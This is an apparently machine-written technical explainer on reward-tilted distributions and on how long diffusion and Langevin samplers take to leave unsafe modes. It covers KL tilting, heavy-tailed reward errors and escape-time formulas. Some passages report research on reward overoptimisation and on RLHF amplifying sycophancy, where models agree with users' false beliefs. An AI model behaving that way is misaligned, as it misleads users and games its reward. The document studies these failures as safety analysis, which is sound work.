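# Can sampling-based policies escape unsafe modes of a reward-tilted distribution?

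## The reward-tilted distribution and the samplers that draw from it

A sampling-based policy is a model that draws its output from a probability distribution through a series of small random steps. The output may be a robot's next movement, a plan, an image or a passage of text. The best-known policies of this kind are diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove a little of it at each step until a usable output remains. A developer typically trains such a model on examples and later wants outputs that also score well on a reward, a function that assigns a number to each output. The reward-tilted distribution is the standard way to define precisely the goal of scoring well while staying close to the examples. It often has several separate clusters of likely outputs, some of which may be unsafe. For instance, one cluster of planned routes might keep to the road while another cuts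 across a pavement. A sampler that moves in small steps can settle into an unsafe cluster and stay there far longer than the cluster's probability warrants.

Most examples in which the output is an action come from robotics. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a planner that denoises a whole sequence of states and actions together as one array. *DIA* (Sohal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion policies as widely used in robotic manipulation because they can represent several distinct ways of doing a task as separate clusters, which a single bell curve cannot. The robot policy π0.5 takes only ten denoising steps by default, according to *Reflex* (2026), a paper on running such policies quickly.

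Outside robotics, people also generate images, molecules and proteins this way and then steer them with rewards (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026, *Are we really tilting?*). Most language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but the model in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) repeatedly refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a commercial diffusion model for text.

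### Where the tilt comes from

Write p(x) for the base distribution, the one the pretrained model samples from, and r(x) for the reward. Maximising expected reward alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring output, including one that scores highly only because the reward function is wrong about it. So the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from p. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(ν‖p), which is the average of log(ν(x)/p(x)) over draws from a candidate distribution ν. It is zero when ν equals p and grows as ν puts probability where p has little. The objective is

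J(ν) = E_ν[r(x)] − (1/λ) KL(ν‖p),

where λ > 0 is the tilt strength: the larger λ is, the cheaper it is to leave p. Now define

π(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z,  with Z = E_p[exp(λ r(x))].

Taking logs gives r(x) = (1/λ)(log π(x) − log p(x) + log Z). Substitute that into J and the log p terms cancel, which leaves

J(ν) = (1/λ) log Z − (1/λ) KL(ν‖π).

The first term does not depend on ν, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when ν = π. So π is the optimum, provided Z and the expectations are finite. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives this short derivation. Janner and colleagues reach the same form by treating high reward as evidence to condition on, with probability exp(r) at each time step of a plan. The conditional distribution over plans is then p times the exponential of the summed reward.

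The exponential depends on the choice of penalty. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, point out that no single distance between distributions is the canonical one, and that other choices lead to other targets and to different algorithmic problems. KL is the common choice, and the one assumed from here on. (Papers differ in notation: some write the tilt as exp(r/α), and Moitra and colleagues use λ for what is here 1/λ.)

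For any two outputs x and y, the ratio π(x)/π(y) equals p(x)/p(y) times exp(λ(r(x) − r(y))). A finite reward can therefore make an output rarer, but it cannot remove one that the base model allows. The tilt moves probability away from unsafe outputs only if r scores them low, and the rewards in most published experiments measure something other than safety, such as whether an image matches its prompt or a robot finishes its task.

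Physicists and statisticians prefer to write the target as an energy,

U(x) = −log p(x) − λ r(x),

so that π(x) ∝ exp(−U(x)). Likely outputs are valleys in this landscape and unlikely ones are high ground. A sampler may also run at a temperature T, drawing from exp(−U(x)/T), or equivalently exp(−βU(x)) with β = 1/T. T = 1 gives the target. λ and T are different controls: λ scales the reward only, while T divides the whole energy, log p included.

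### Langevin sampling and the denoising pass

The simplest sampler for a known energy follows the Langevin equation,

dX = −∇U(X) dt + √(2T) dB.

The first term pulls the current point X downhill. The second adds random jitter, with B a Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. Since −∇U = ∇log p + λ∇r, the sampler needs gradients only, and the normalising constant Z, which nobody can usually compute, drops out. A computer takes steps of finite size h:

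Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ − h∇U(Xₙ) + √(2hT) ξₙ,

with ξₙ a fresh standard Gaussian draw each time.

A large cloud of such points has a density q that obeys ∂q/∂t = ∇·(q∇U + T∇q). If q is proportional to exp(−U/T), then T∇q = −q∇U, so the bracket vanishes and the density does not change. The distribution proportional to exp(−U/T) is therefore invariant under these dynamics, meaning that a cloud that starts with this distribution keeps it. In *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, Lu (2026) warns that invariance alone does not show that a cloud starting elsewhere will reach this distribution, since the rule "never move" leaves every distribution invariant. Lu also uses a target with two clusters to distinguish sampling from optimisation. If half the probability lies near each of two modes, an optimiser succeeds by returning either one, but a sampler must visit both equally often.

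Finite steps also bias the samples. For a standard Gaussian target at T = 1, Lu computes that the discrete rule settles to a variance of 2/(2 − h) instead of 1. With h = 0.1, that variance is about 5% too large, however long the chain runs. An accept-or-reject test after each step removes the bias, but it requires the ratio of target densities at the old and new points, which a gradient alone does not provide.

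To train a diffusion model, developers add Gaussian noise to the data in stages until almost nothing of the original is left, and a network learns the score at each stage, which is the gradient of the log density of the noised data. Knowing the score is equivalent to knowing the best guess at the clean sample behind a noisy one. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and works back through the stages, each time moving along the score and adding a smaller amount of fresh noise. Each update resembles a Langevin step, but the density it follows changes from nearly featureless to fully detailed, and the process ends after a fixed number of steps. With exact scores and fine enough steps, the result is a draw from p, and the sampler doesn't have to wait for a chance crossing between clusters. Drawing from the tilted π the same way requires adding the term ∇log E[exp(λ r(X₀)) | Xₜ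 = x] to the score, where X₀ is the clean output and the expectation is over all the outputs that the noisy state x could become. Lu calls this expectation intractable, and practical methods approximate it.

Both kinds of sampler matter for rewards, and some methods combine them. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies image generators that run a Langevin-type chain over the starting noise before denoising. Text tokens are discrete and have no gradient to follow, so for text a chain that jumps between finitely many states replaces the Langevin equation, though the vocabulary below still applies.

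### Modes, barriers and mixing

A mode is a local peak of the density, which is a local minimum of the energy. Its basin is the set of points from which moving downhill in energy leads to that minimum. *Exit event from a metastable state and Eyring-Kramers law* (2018) describes Langevin motion as drifting towards the minimum of its current basin, with noise occasionally moving it into another.

To move from one mode to another, a sampler has to climb an energy barrier. Each path between the two modes has a highest-energy point, and the mathematical literature, for example *Metastability for general dynamics with rare transitions* (2014), calls the lowest of these the communication height. The barrier is the communication height minus the energy at the starting mode, so it differs by direction, and leaving a shallow mode for a deep one is easier than coming back.

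When barriers are high compared with T, the process becomes metastable. It settles quickly within one basin and crosses to another only after a very long time. *Shape optimization of metastable states* (2025) defines metastability by this separation of timescales. Metastability can also come from entropic barriers, which Lelièvre (2012) distinguishes from energetic ones in *Two mathematical tools to analyze metastable stochastic processes*. An entropic barrier is like a narrow door in a large, flat room. A walker has nothing to climb but still takes a very long time to find the way out. A low energy barrier therefore doesn't guarantee a quick escape, especially in a space with thousands of dimensions.

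Oh and colleagues give an example from layout-to-image generation, where each object must appear inside a given box. A chain reaches an image with two of four boxes correct. Fixing the other two takes a large change, but almost every large change lowers the score sharply, so the chain rejects it. The reward here measures layout, not harm, but the trap depends only on the shape of the landscape, so an unsafe cluster of the same shape would trap a sampler just as well. How often harm-related rewards produce such shapes is a separate empirical question.

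Total variation distance measures how far a sampler is from its target by the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any single event. It suits this problem because "the output is unsafe" is an event. If the sampler's distribution after n steps is within ε of the target in total variation, its chance of an unsafe output is at most the target's unsafe mass plus ε. Because the guarantee is additive, it is less useful for rare harms. With ε = 0.01, for example, it cannot show that the failure rate is below one in a million. Lu splits the distance into the error from stopping too early, which more steps reduce, and the error that remains however many steps are run, because the sampler's long-run distribution differs slightly from the target.

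The mixing time is the number of steps after which the distance between the sampler's current and long-run distributions falls below a chosen threshold from any allowed start. The spectral gap determines how quickly that distance shrinks. For example, suppose a sampler has two states, safe and unsafe, and moves from unsafe to safe with probability 0.001 per step and back with probability 0.0001. In the long run it spends one eleventh of its time, about 9%, in the unsafe state. The gap is the sum of the two probabilities, 0.0011, and the difference between the current probability of being unsafe and the long-run figure shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.0011 per step. If the sampler starts in the unsafe state, the probability that it is there is still 91% after 100 steps and 39% after 1,000, and it takes about 4,100 steps to come within one percentage point of the long-run figure.

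For Langevin sampling at T = 1, the spectral gap is 1/C, where C is the Poincaré constant used in *Provable Convergence and Limitations of Geometric Tempering for Langevin Dynamics* (Chehab, Korba and colleagues, 2024). It is the smallest constant for which Var(f) ≤ C·E[|∇f|²] holds under the target for every smooth function f. Suppose f equals 0 on one cluster and 1 on another. Its variance is large, but its slope is non-zero only in the almost empty stretch between them, so E[|∇f|²] is small. C must therefore be very large, which makes the gap very small. A related constant, the log-Sobolev constant, governs how fast the KL divergence decays, and Chehab and colleagues note that for mixtures of Gaussians it can grow exponentially with the distance between modes. Mixing is called torpid when the rate of convergence falls exponentially with the size of the problem. These constants describe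 convergence from the worst starting distribution. A sampler that starts with the right share of its draws in each cluster doesn't have to wait for draws to cross between them, which is why so much work goes into initialisation.

### Sampler steps and environment steps

A policy that acts in the world involves both denoising steps and the time steps of the plan, and Janner and colleagues point out the ambiguity this creates in their notation. Diffuser observes the current state, fills a plan with noise, denoises it over N steps, executes the first action, and begins again with a new observation and new noise. Many robot policies execute several actions per call. *Reflex* describes a trade-off between the coherence of a long predicted sequence and the earlier correction that comes from executing only its first part. An episode of 500 control steps with 25 executed per call would need 20 calls.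 At ten denoising steps per call, the episode would use 200 in total, but each draw would get only ten.

Mixing times count sampler steps within one call, during which the environment does not change. A sampler stuck in an unsafe mode is stuck only for that call. In the setup of Sohal and colleagues, the next call restarts from fresh noise and may land elsewhere. But by then the robot has acted, and the new call has a new target distribution, set by the situation the action led to. A long episode does not make up for too few steps per call, because the steps of separate calls do not add up to one long run.

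For any such policy, we still need to ask whether the target puts little probability on unsafe outputs, and then whether the sampler reaches the target in the steps available to it. The question about the target comes first because, in the two-room example, even a perfect sampler would be unsafe 9% of the time, and more mixing would not lower that figure.

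## How much probability the target itself gives to unsafe outputs

Take a base model with two modes. It gives 90% of its probability to an unsafe mode and 10% to a safe one, so q = 0.1. The reward is constant on each mode, and Δ is the safe mode's reward minus the unsafe mode's. The tilt multiplies the safe mode's probability, relative to the unsafe mode's, by exp(λΔ). After normalising,

unsafe mass = (1 − q) / ((1 − q) + q exp(λΔ)) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 exp(λΔ)).

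At λΔ = 5 the exponential is about 148, and the unsafe mass is 0.9/15.7, or 5.7%. A perfect sampler would produce an unsafe output about once in every 17 draws. At λΔ = 6.8 the unsafe mass falls to about 1%. If the reward is wrongly higher for the unsafe mode, with λΔ = −1, the unsafe mass is 96%, which is higher than under the base model.

The logarithm of the odds of an unsafe output is log((1 − q)/q) − λΔ. The base model contributes log 9, about 2.2, so the first 2.2 units of λΔ only bring the two modes level. After that, each tenfold cut in unsafe mass costs roughly another 2.3. For two equal modes, where Dandapanthula and Boffi give the safe probability as 1/(1 + exp(−λΔ)), a λΔ of 5 would already leave only 0.7% unsafe. Solving for the gap that leaves unsafe mass ε gives

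λΔ = log[(1 − q)(1 − ε) / (qε)],

which is 6.8 for one in a hundred and 16 for one in a million. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same threshold for a different purpose, to explain why reasoning models trained on rewards end up using a single strategy. There the concentration is the problem. Here it is what a developer wants, provided that the favoured mode is the safe one.

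The derivative of the unsafe mass m with respect to λ is −Δ·m(1 − m), so whether m rises or falls depends only on the sign of Δ. With a correct reward, every increase in λ lowers m. With the mistaken reward, doubling λ raises m from 96% to 98.5%. The average reward rises with λ in both cases, so it doesn't show which one applies. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) shows that the derivative of the average reward with respect to λ equals the variance of the reward under the target, which is never negative.

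*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) generalizes the good case by proving that if the reward equals the probability that an output is acceptable, tilting never lowers the share of outputs above any given level of acceptability. But such a reward lies between 0 and 1, so Δ is at most 1, and reaching 1% in the example would require a λ of at least 6.8.

### Rewards that are wrong about some outputs

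Real rewards vary within a mode. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula for this case. Let M_unsafe be the average of exp(λr) over the base model's unsafe outputs, and M_safe the same average over its safe ones. The tilt multiplies the odds of an unsafe output by M_unsafe/M_safe. This ratio depends on the difference in average reward when λ is small, while a few extreme rewards can dominate it when λ is large.

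Suppose safe outputs score 1 and unsafe outputs score 0, except that one unsafe output in a million mistakenly scores 3. The gap between the average safe and unsafe scores is still almost exactly 1. But the unsafe mass is 21% at λ = 5 and 88% at λ = 6.8, compared with 5.7% and 1% under the formula for constant rewards. It is lowest near λ = 4.4, at just under 15%, and rises as λ increases further.

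Shapira and colleagues also measured how often the reward gap favours sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each factual question containing a mistake, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the replies with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then drew N ordinary replies per question and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The unsafe-mass formula needs both the reward gap and the base model's own rate of agreement. The first experiment gives only the gap, because the model was told to write 64 replies of each kind.

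They also derive a correction that subtracts just enough reward from each sycophantic reply to bring the rate of sycophancy back to the base model's. In the two-mode example with λΔ = −1, this correction returns the unsafe mass to 90%, so being no worse than the base model is a weak standard when the base model is bad. Reducing the unsafe mass to 1% would require a penalty nearly eight times as large and a detector that reliably recognises unsafe outputs.

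Pass/fail checks have a different limit. If the reward is 1 for outputs that pass a check and 0 for the rest, the target approaches the base model filtered to passing outputs as λ grows. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this filtered model as the ideal result, but predicts that a trained network pushed hard towards it will often collapse onto a few passing outputs instead. If the check passes 95% of safe outputs and 5% of unsafe ones, the filtered base model in the example is still 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, unsafe, and no tilt strength can get below that. Bringing it to 1% would require a check that passes only about one unsafe output in a thousand. When a check is worse than chance, training on it pushes probability towards the bad outputs. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that a KL penalty then stops the bad share from reaching 100%, though it can come arbitrarily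 close.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers who train language models on human feedback rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from reward errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential. Their construction raises the probability that an output scores above a high threshold t to c/t. The average reward then rises by about c or more, while the KL divergence from the original model is at most about (c/t)·log(1/P(r > t)), which approaches zero as t grows. For example, if P(r > t) was originally 1/t³, then with c = 10 and t = 10,000 the average reward rises by at least 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.02.

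The resulting policy differs from the base on only one output in a thousand. If the base is 90% unsafe, the policy is still about 90% unsafe, even though its average reward is much higher. The exact tilt is undefined when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its normalising constant Z = E[exp(λr)] is at least exp(λx)·P(r > x) for every x, and that product grows without limit as x increases. Z is therefore infinite for every λ > 0, so a sampler has no target to converge to.

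Kwa and colleagues examined how likely this is in practice by scoring up to 30,000 token sequences with two open reward models and searching for adversarial ones. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A policy that produced the best adversarial sequence 1% of the time would raise average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL of about 13 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). They add that training may not find their low-KL policies, which are only one family of high scorers, and that the problem cannot occur if the reward is bounded. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. But quality has fallen under strong optimisation of small reward models, where they suggest the errors depend on quality, so light tails alone are not much reassurance.

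Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making any output many times likelier than it was. The optimum then reweights the base by a power of the reward above a threshold instead of an exponential. For a broad class of heavy tails, they prove that a fixed limit on the divergence permits only a bounded gain in reward. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a small reward model, whose scores they raised to powers of up to 10 to create heavy tails, and judged the results with a stronger reward model. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed under KL, but mostly rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. Zhang and colleagues stress that the heavy tails were artificial. The evaluation also used a general preference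 score, not the share of harmful outputs.

Neither penalty corrects a reward that favors unsafe outputs. In the two-mode example, the penalty for moving all the probability to the safe mode is log 10, or 2.3 nats, while the penalty for moving it all to the unsafe mode is log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. These values are the same under KL and every Rényi order. The penalty is smaller for the unsafe mode because the base model is already mostly unsafe. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues more generally that KL control limits the damage a faulty reward can do but does not correct the reward, and recommends improving the reward itself.

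### Reward temperature and density temperature

"Lowering the temperature" can mean two different things, and they can move the unsafe mass in opposite directions. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, study targets of the form p(x)^a exp(b·r(x)), which covers both. Reward temperature keeps a = 1 and sets b = λ/T, so changing it is the same as changing λ. Density temperature, which is the T of the Langevin equation, sets a = 1/T and b = λ/T. (With no reward, it gives p^(1/T), known for language models as the power distribution.)

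Under reward temperature, the unsafe mass in the example is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 exp(λΔ/T)). This approaches the base model's 90% as T increases, while lowering T toward zero concentrates all the probability on whichever mode has the higher reward.

Density temperature also depends on how wide the modes are. Suppose each is a Gaussian bump in d dimensions, with probability w under the target and standard deviation s. Its peak height is proportional to w/s^d. Raising the density to the power 1/T changes the height to (w/s^d)^(1/T) and stretches the width by √T, the same factor for both modes. As long as the modes stay well separated, the odds of an unsafe output become

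(w_unsafe / w_safe)^(1/T) · V^(1 − 1/T),

where V = (s_unsafe/s_safe)^d is the ratio of the two modes' volumes. The table gives the unsafe mass for λΔ = 5 in ten dimensions, where doubling the width multiplies the volume by 1,024. The first row is the limit of each formula.

| T | Reward temperature | Density temperature, equal widths | Density temperature, unsafe mode twice as wide | Density temperature, unsafe mode half as wide |
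|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 90% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 42% | 20% | 89% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 0.0004% | 79% |
| Towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the last column, the reward is correct and the target is 94% safe at T = 1, but halving the density temperature makes it 79% unsafe. The unsafe mode has little probability at T = 1, but it is so narrow that its peak density is 62 times that of the safe mode. As T falls to zero, the probability concentrates at the points of lowest energy, which need not be those with the highest reward. At high density temperature, wide modes gain probability and a narrow safe mode loses almost all of its own, which is a problem for tempering methods.

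When the two modes are equally deep, their peak heights are equal and the odds reduce to V at every temperature. An unsafe mode twice as wide as the safe one then holds 99.9% of the probability. For modes that are not round, the curvature of the energy at the minimum replaces width. At low temperature, each mode's share is proportional to exp(−U_min/T)/√det H, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy at the minimum, so the flatter of two equally deep modes has the larger share.

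### What to measure before choosing a sampler

The first step is to estimate the base mass by sampling outputs from the base model, without any reward, and having people or a judge independent of the reward label each one safe or unsafe. With 1,000 draws and a true unsafe rate of 90%, the standard error is about one percentage point. If safe outputs are rare, the sample has to be large enough to contain a fair number of them.

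The next step is to score the same outputs. For each λ, the sum of exp(λr) over the unsafe draws divided by the sum over all the draws estimates the target's unsafe mass. Unlike a difference in average reward, this estimate accounts for variation within each mode.

That estimate misses rare reward errors, so they need a separate search. In the one-in-a-million example, 1,000 draws have less than a 0.1% chance of including the mis-scored output, so the estimate at λ = 6.8 would be near 1% when the true value is 88%. For an error of that size to add no more than about one percentage point, its base probability would have to be around one in a billion, which is far too rare for random sampling to check. A developer can instead search for unsafe outputs with high scores, as Kwa and colleagues did for high-scoring text in general, or cap the reward. Capping it at 1, the safe mode's score, brings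 the unsafe mass back to 1%. However, Kwa and colleagues warn that capping can distort a reward whose extremes matter, such as a trading agent's profits.

A developer can also use a small set of trusted labels to help set the exponents a and b. Wang and colleagues choose them by gradient ascent on the average true score over that set, and they allow b to be negative in case higher rewards go with lower true scores. They tested this on visual questions and mathematics, with correctness as the true score. A developer concerned with safety would need safety labels instead, and the fitted exponents would still not account for errors too rare to appear in the labeled set.

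If the estimated unsafe mass is too high at every usable λ, the developer needs a better reward, a safer base model or a different objective. *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (Howard and Nüsken, 2026) defines the reward on the whole output distribution, so a developer can aim directly for a chosen balance between modes. The paper tests the method on low-dimensional examples and protein shapes. The method would still need a way to tell the unsafe mode from the safe one.

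## How long Langevin sampling takes to leave an unsafe mode

Suppose the reward is correct and the target distribution assigns only 2% probability to unsafe outputs. A Langevin sampler that starts in the unsafe mode will still produce unsafe outputs until noise moves it out of that mode. If the energy barrier between the modes is much higher than the temperature T, a formula from chemical physics gives the average time this takes.

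### Arrhenius' law and the Eyring–Kramers formula

Let x be the lowest point of the unsafe well and z the lowest pass to the safe one, so the barrier is ΔU = U(z) − U(x). The pass is a saddle, where the energy falls in one direction and rises in all others. Arrhenius' law holds that the mean escape time E[τ] grows like exp(ΔU/T). *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (Bouchet and Reygner, 2015) states the law more exactly: T·log E[τ] tends to ΔU as T goes to zero.

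The exponential comes from how unlikely the sampler is to move uphill. Berglund (2011) sketches the argument in *Kramers' law*, a survey of the mathematics. At low temperature, the probability that the sampler follows a given path φ is roughly exp(−I/(2T)), where I = ½∫|φ′ + ∇U|² dt measures how far the path departs from noise-free descent. Expanding the square turns I into ½∫|φ′ − ∇U|² dt plus twice the energy gained along the path. The integral is zero when the path is a descent run backwards, so the smallest possible I for a climb to the pass is 2ΔU, which gives a probability of about exp(−ΔU/T). After each failed attempt the sampler falls back and starts again, so it needs about exp(ΔU/T) attempts on average.

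Arrhenius' law leaves out the constant in front of the exponential. The Eyring–Kramers formula supplies it:

E[τ] ≈ (2π/κ) · √(|det H(z)| / det H(x)) · exp(ΔU/T),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of U, and κ is the size of its one negative eigenvalue at the saddle. Eyring and Kramers published their work in 1935 and 1940, but according to Berglund a full proof in more than one dimension came only in 2004.

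The escape time depends on the curvature at the minimum through det H(x), which is small when the well is wide, so the sampler takes longer to leave a wide well. At the saddle, low curvature across the path shortens the escape time because the pass is broad. Low curvature along the path lengthens it, since the sampler drifts back and forth on the flat summit and often returns to the well it came from. In many dimensions these factors multiply. Suppose a problem has 100 dimensions, and in each of the 99 directions across the path the energy curves twice as sharply at the saddle as at the minimum. The escape time is then longer by a factor of 2^(99/2), or about 8 × 10¹⁴, than if the curvatures were equal, for the same barrier height.

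The formula is a low-temperature approximation whose relative error shrinks roughly like √T. It also requires the energy to be quadratic near the minimum and the saddle. If the saddle is flatter than that, Arrhenius' exponential still applies but the prefactor changes, and Berglund gives a case in which the prefactor gains a factor of T^(1/4).

### A double well

Take the one-dimensional energy U = x⁴/4 − x²/2, one of Berglund's examples. It has two equal wells, at x = −1 and x = 1, and a saddle at 0. Call the left well unsafe. The barrier is 1/4, and the second derivative is 2 at each minimum and −1 at the saddle, so

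E[τ] ≈ (2π/√2) exp(0.25/T) ≈ 4.44 exp(0.25/T).

The formula gives a mean escape time of about 660 at T = 0.05, 98,000 at T = 0.025 and 2.2 billion at T = 0.0125. Each halving of T squares the exponential factor. These are times in the Langevin equation, so a sampler with step size h = 0.01 needs 100 steps per unit of time, or about 66,000 steps at T = 0.05. Berglund also gives an exact integral for the mean in one dimension. It comes to about 730 at T = 0.05, so the formula is roughly 10% too low there.

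The escape time is random, and at low temperature its distribution is close to exponential, so the chance that the sampler is still in the unsafe well after time t is about exp(−t/E[τ]). At T = 0.05, a run of 1,000 steps with h = 0.01 covers 10 units of time and has a 1.5% chance of escaping. A 99% chance of escaping requires a run 4.6 times as long as the mean escape time. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so a sampler that has been in the well for a long time has the same expected remaining time there as one that has just arrived.

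For a real model nobody has the barrier written down, and direct measurement takes too long when the barrier is high. Escapes at a higher temperature are quicker to observe, and the formula converts one temperature into another:

τ_low = τ_high · exp(ΔU(1/T_low − 1/T_high)).

A developer can also use this relation to estimate the barrier ΔU, which is the slope when the logarithm of the mean escape time, measured at a few high temperatures, is plotted against 1/T. *Exit event from a metastable state and Eyring-Kramers law* describes temperature accelerated dynamics, a molecular simulation method that uses the same conversion for a well with several exits. The first exit found at high temperature may not be the first at low temperature, because cooling slows exits with different barriers by different amounts. The method therefore converts the time for each exit separately, keeps the shortest,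 and continues until another exit is very unlikely to change the answer. Both uses assume that the low-temperature formula holds at the higher temperature.

### How the shape of the reward changes the escape time

The simplest reward that favours the right-hand well is r(x) = x. With λ = 0.1, it changes the energy to x⁴/4 − x²/2 − 0.1x, which raises the unsafe well by nearly 0.1 and lowers the safe one by about as much. The barrier out of the unsafe well falls from 0.25 to 0.158, and the barrier for returning rises to 0.357. At T = 0.05, the mean escape time drops from 660 to 115, while the mean return time rises to about 5,400. The target's unsafe mass is then 2.1%. At λ ≈ 0.385, the unsafe well disappears, and the gradient alone carries the sampler out.

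Suppose the reward is instead a pass/fail check that adds a flat penalty R = 0.2 to the energy of every point with x < 0. The energy gap between the wells is the same as with the sloping reward, and at T = 0.05 the target has almost the same unsafe mass, 1.8%. But the gradient of a flat penalty is zero on both sides of the boundary, and a plain Langevin step uses only the gradient, so the sampler moves exactly as it would without the reward. It leaves the unsafe well after 660 units of time on average, returns at the same rate, and in the long run spends half its time there. A longer run or a larger penalty makes no difference. Guidance in diffusion models has the same limitation when it relies on the gradient of such a check.

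A Metropolis accept/reject step corrects the long-run distribution. The sampler proposes a Langevin step from x to y and accepts it with probability

min(1, π(y)k(x|y) / (π(x)k(y|x))),

where k(y|x) is the density with which the sampler proposes y from x, and π here is the target at the sampler's temperature. A step from the unsafe side to the safe side gains a factor of exp(R/T), which is about 55 at T = 0.05, and a step the other way loses the same factor. The sampler then returns so rarely that its unsafe share settles at the correct 1.8%.

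However, the penalty barely speeds up escape. While the sampler moves within the unsafe region, its current point and its proposal carry the same penalty, which cancels in the acceptance ratio. The sampler has to climb the same hill as before, and the penalty helps only at the top. There, a sampler without the penalty is equally likely to fall to either side, while one with a large penalty nearly always continues to the safe side. Berglund's one-dimensional integral shows that, for small steps, the penalty multiplies the return time by (1 + exp(R/T))/2 and the escape time by (1 + exp(−R/T))/2, so even a very large penalty cuts the escape time by no more than half.

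| T | No reward, or flat penalty with gradient only | Flat penalty with accept/reject | Sloping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 660 | 340 | 115 |
| 0.025 | 98,000 | 49,000 | 2,700 |
| 0.0125 | 2.2 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.5 million |

The escape time also depends on where the check starts to fail outputs. If it fails only outputs at x < −0.5, part of the way down the unsafe side, the sampler has to climb about 0.14 instead of 0.25 before the accept/reject step helps it. If the check also fails some points beyond the saddle, the penalty raises the saddle by as much as the well, and the escape time doesn't change. For a quick escape, a developer therefore needs a reward that increases along the way out of the unsafe mode, as well as a large difference between the modes.

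Cooling has two opposite effects here. With the sloping reward, reducing T from 0.05 to 0.0125 cuts the target's unsafe mass from 2.1% to about one in seven million, but raises the mean escape time from 115 to 1.5 million. (Simulated annealing therefore depends on the largest barrier that a sampler may have to cross to reach the best well, which its theory calls the critical depth.)

One can also speed up the sampler without changing the target. Lee and Seo (2020), in *Non-Reversible Metastable Diffusions with Gibbs Invariant Measure I*, add a swirling force to the Langevin equation that is perpendicular to the gradient and has no sources or sinks. They prove that the target remains invariant and that escape is never slower at low temperature. But the added force changes only κ, which is part of the constant in front of the exponential, and not the exponential itself. At a two-dimensional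 saddle that curves equally sharply in both directions, a swirling force ten times as strong as the gradient makes escape about ten times faster. That is little help when the exponential factor, exp(0.25/T), is 485 million at T = 0.0125. A stronger force also generally requires smaller steps.

### From escape times to mixing times

With two wells, Langevin sampling at low temperature behaves much like the earlier two-state chain, so its spectral gap is approximately the escape rate plus the return rate. For the double well without a reward at T = 0.05, each rate is 1/660 and the gap is 1/330. With the sloping reward, the gap is 1/115 + 1/5,400, or about 1/113, and a sampler that starts in the unsafe well takes about 520 units of time to come within one percentage point of the target's unsafe mass. When one well is clearly deeper, the rate out of the shallower well makes up most of the sum,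 and Lee and Seo prove that the mean time to leave that well is then the inverse of the gap.

The gap is therefore a poor guide to escape time when the unsafe well is deeper. Reversing the sign of the sloping reward, so that it mistakenly favours the unsafe well, leaves the gap at 1/113. The sampler still converges quickly, but to a target that is 98% unsafe, and a run that starts in the unsafe well takes 5,400 units of time on average to leave.

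*Exit event from a metastable state and Eyring-Kramers law* reports a theorem that, for an energy with m local minima whose barriers all differ, the dynamics has m − 1 very small non-zero rates. Each rate is the inverse of the mean time to go from one minimum to any deeper one, and the smallest is the spectral gap. A small gap might therefore reflect a slow crossing between two safe modes, which has no effect on the unsafe mass.

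The mean can also be misleading when there are three wells. Berglund describes a sampler that starts in a shallow well and usually goes straight to the deepest one. Very rarely, it falls first into a third well and stays there so long that these detours dominate the mean. For example, if one run in 1,000 takes a detour lasting a million units of time, the mean is at least 1,000 even if every other run finishes within 50. For a safety estimate, the fraction of runs still in an unsafe mode when the sampling budget ends is more useful than the mean.

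### Gaussian mixtures in high dimensions

The Eyring–Kramers formula applies when the dimension is fixed and the temperature falls, whereas generative models sample at a fixed temperature in thousands of dimensions. *On the Mode-Seeking Properties of Langevin Dynamics* (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024) studies Langevin sampling at T = 1 on a mixture of Gaussians in d dimensions. One component is wider than all the others and fills the space between them. The paper assumes that the number of components grows more slowly than d, that each component keeps a fixed share of the probability, and that the centres of the narrow components lie within a distance proportional to √d of the wide one's centre. The sampler uses the exact gradient and starts at a point drawn from the wide component.

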